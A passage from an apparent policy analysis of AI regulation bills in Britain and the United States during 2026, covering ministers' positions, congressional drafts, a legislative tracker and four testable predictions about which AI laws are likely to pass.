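Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, got further with a broader bill on AI regulation. He introduced it in November 2023, and it reached third reading, the last stage in the Lords, by May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*. It never reached the Commons because a general election came first. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025). It had not become law by the end of 2026.

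Failed bills can still influence legislation. In 2018 one MP blocked a backbench bill against upskirting, the taking of photographs under someone's clothes, and the government then introduced its own. The Institute for Government says backbenchers now often use bills to make a case that ministers might take up. Backbench bills can also address major issues, as they did in the 1960s when they legalised abortion and suspended the death penalty. Sobel's bill is therefore best judged by whether ministers borrow from it.

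### Where the British government stood

Ministers rejected the ban but were less definite about other laws. On the day Sobel introduced his bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. A week later, a spokesperson warned against assuming that current rules would be enough as AI improves, according to *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

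Andy Burnham went much further in describing the danger when he gave evidence to MPs on 30 November. He said AI might soon improve itself "without human direction", in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20. But he wanted international principles before any AI bill. G20 leaders are due to meet in November 2027, and the government had no timetable for its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

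Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why he opposed a domestic law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He worried mainly that companies would respond by withholding their best models from Britain. He also did not want to make independent testing before release a legal duty, although the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for such testing to become normal. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that officials feared the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

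Reynolds has a point about early access, because the companies grant it voluntarily and could withdraw it. His broader argument is weaker, because American companies went on selling their main models in Europe after the AI Act's duties for them began in August 2025, although they would lose a much bigger market by leaving the EU than by leaving Britain. Liam Byrne, who had questioned Burnham, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

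### Where the American bills stood

In Washington the obstacles are the leaders who control the floor, disagreement between the parties, and the president. In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill, which its supporters hoped to introduce within days. LaCasse's account traces those talks largely to Jacob Coxon's resignation about a week earlier. By the end of the month they had stalled without agreement on what the bill should say, and Cruz said he was "frustrated", according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

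Donald Trump also opposed regulation that September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Democrats made large gains in the November midterm elections, and Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would still have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and welcomes the veto threat as a way to keep any law light.

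By December, members had nevertheless produced more serious drafts than ever before. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
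| Artificial Superintelligence Bill (UK) | Alex Sobel | Introduced; government opposed |
| Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill (UK) | Lord Holmes | Reintroduced in the Lords in 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Introduced |
| Bipartisan Senate safety bill (US) | Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar | Talks stalled in September |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Lori Trahan | Revised |
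| MONITOR Act (US) | Senator Adam Schiff (not the political scientist) | Newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft |

Incidents have already affected what members want in these drafts. The Hugging Face attack led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to ask in August for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

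Concern can also lead to action without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They add that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a model's release, would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. A president who simply opposed regulation would be unlikely to allow that practice. A study that counted only statutes would miss both the audit deadline and Burnham's cabinet committee, but a later government can drop such measures much more easily than it can repeal a law.

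### Which risks get into law

Lists of AI bills are common, but few record which risks the bills address. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of bills in Congress, sorts them by subject. On 3 August 2026, it listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes.

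The tracker's section on civil liberties and consumer protection has 27 entries. By a rough count from Steptoe's descriptions, 15 deal with faked images, voices, identities or election material. Others cover subjects such as musicians' bargaining rights and insurance claims. Readers would not expect to find loss of control under that heading, so its absence means little. The bills that had advanced furthest are better evidence. One that lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue had passed the Senate, and a package on children's online safety, including rules for chatbots, had passed the House.

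The tracker is selective and predates the drafts of late 2026, so it can't show how often legislation addresses loss of control. A proper count would classify the text of each bill by the risks it addresses and separate duties from preambles. Otherwise the EU's recital 110 would count for as much as a legal power to shut a model down. The count would also have to include laws like South Korea's that may cover loss of control without naming it.

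### Four predictions

What ministers say should predict a government bill better than the number of backbench speeches does, because ministers control most of the time in the Commons and introduce nearly all the bills that pass. But some of their statements are more useful than others. In December 2025, Kanishka Narayan wrote in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", and no bill followed. Early in 2026 a Lords minister apparently told peers, "We will legislate where necessary", but added that Britain had to stay competitive (Westminster Brief, 2026). Burnham's evidence in November was far stronger, and within a week Reynolds had argued against a law.

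All three statements accept that there is a danger, but none says that Britain needs new legal powers to deal with it. So a change in the diagnostic frame is probably a weak sign of legislation, and a change in the response frame a much better one. In Britain, this prediction fails if the government introduces a frontier AI bill while ministers are still arguing against domestic law, or if ministers call for new powers for two years and introduce nothing. To test whether a minister's call for powers predicts legislation better than a surge in backbench speeches, researchers would need to record both signals every six months in many parliaments and see which more often came before a government bill. If the surges came before bills just as often, the prediction would be wrong.

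The first binding national rules in Britain or the United States are more likely to come in a bill about something else than in a ban on superintelligence. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already has government support and, according to Business Quarter, includes ways to add requirements later. The annual US defence bill has included AI provisions before. This prediction would be wrong if Sobel's bill, the Sanders–Casar bill or another separate law on frontier AI passed first.

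Legislatures will probably also require companies to test models and report incidents before they ban systems or require shutdown mechanisms. The EU and California both followed this order, and California's governor signed audit laws two years after rejecting a bill that required a shutdown mechanism. Companies accept testing more easily, and OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory safety requirements in September 2026. This prediction is wrong if a national legislature bans a kind of frontier AI or requires a shutdown mechanism before it requires any testing.

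In the United States, a change in the president's position should affect the chances of a frontier AI law more than another year of hearings would. House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI if they won the chamber, which would produce a lot of testimony but perhaps no law. The prediction would be wrong if Congress passed a frontier AI law over a veto. It would also look doubtful if the president asked for such a law and Congress had not passed one by the end of 2028, because the disagreement that stopped Cruz and Klobuchar would then seem to be the bigger obstacle.
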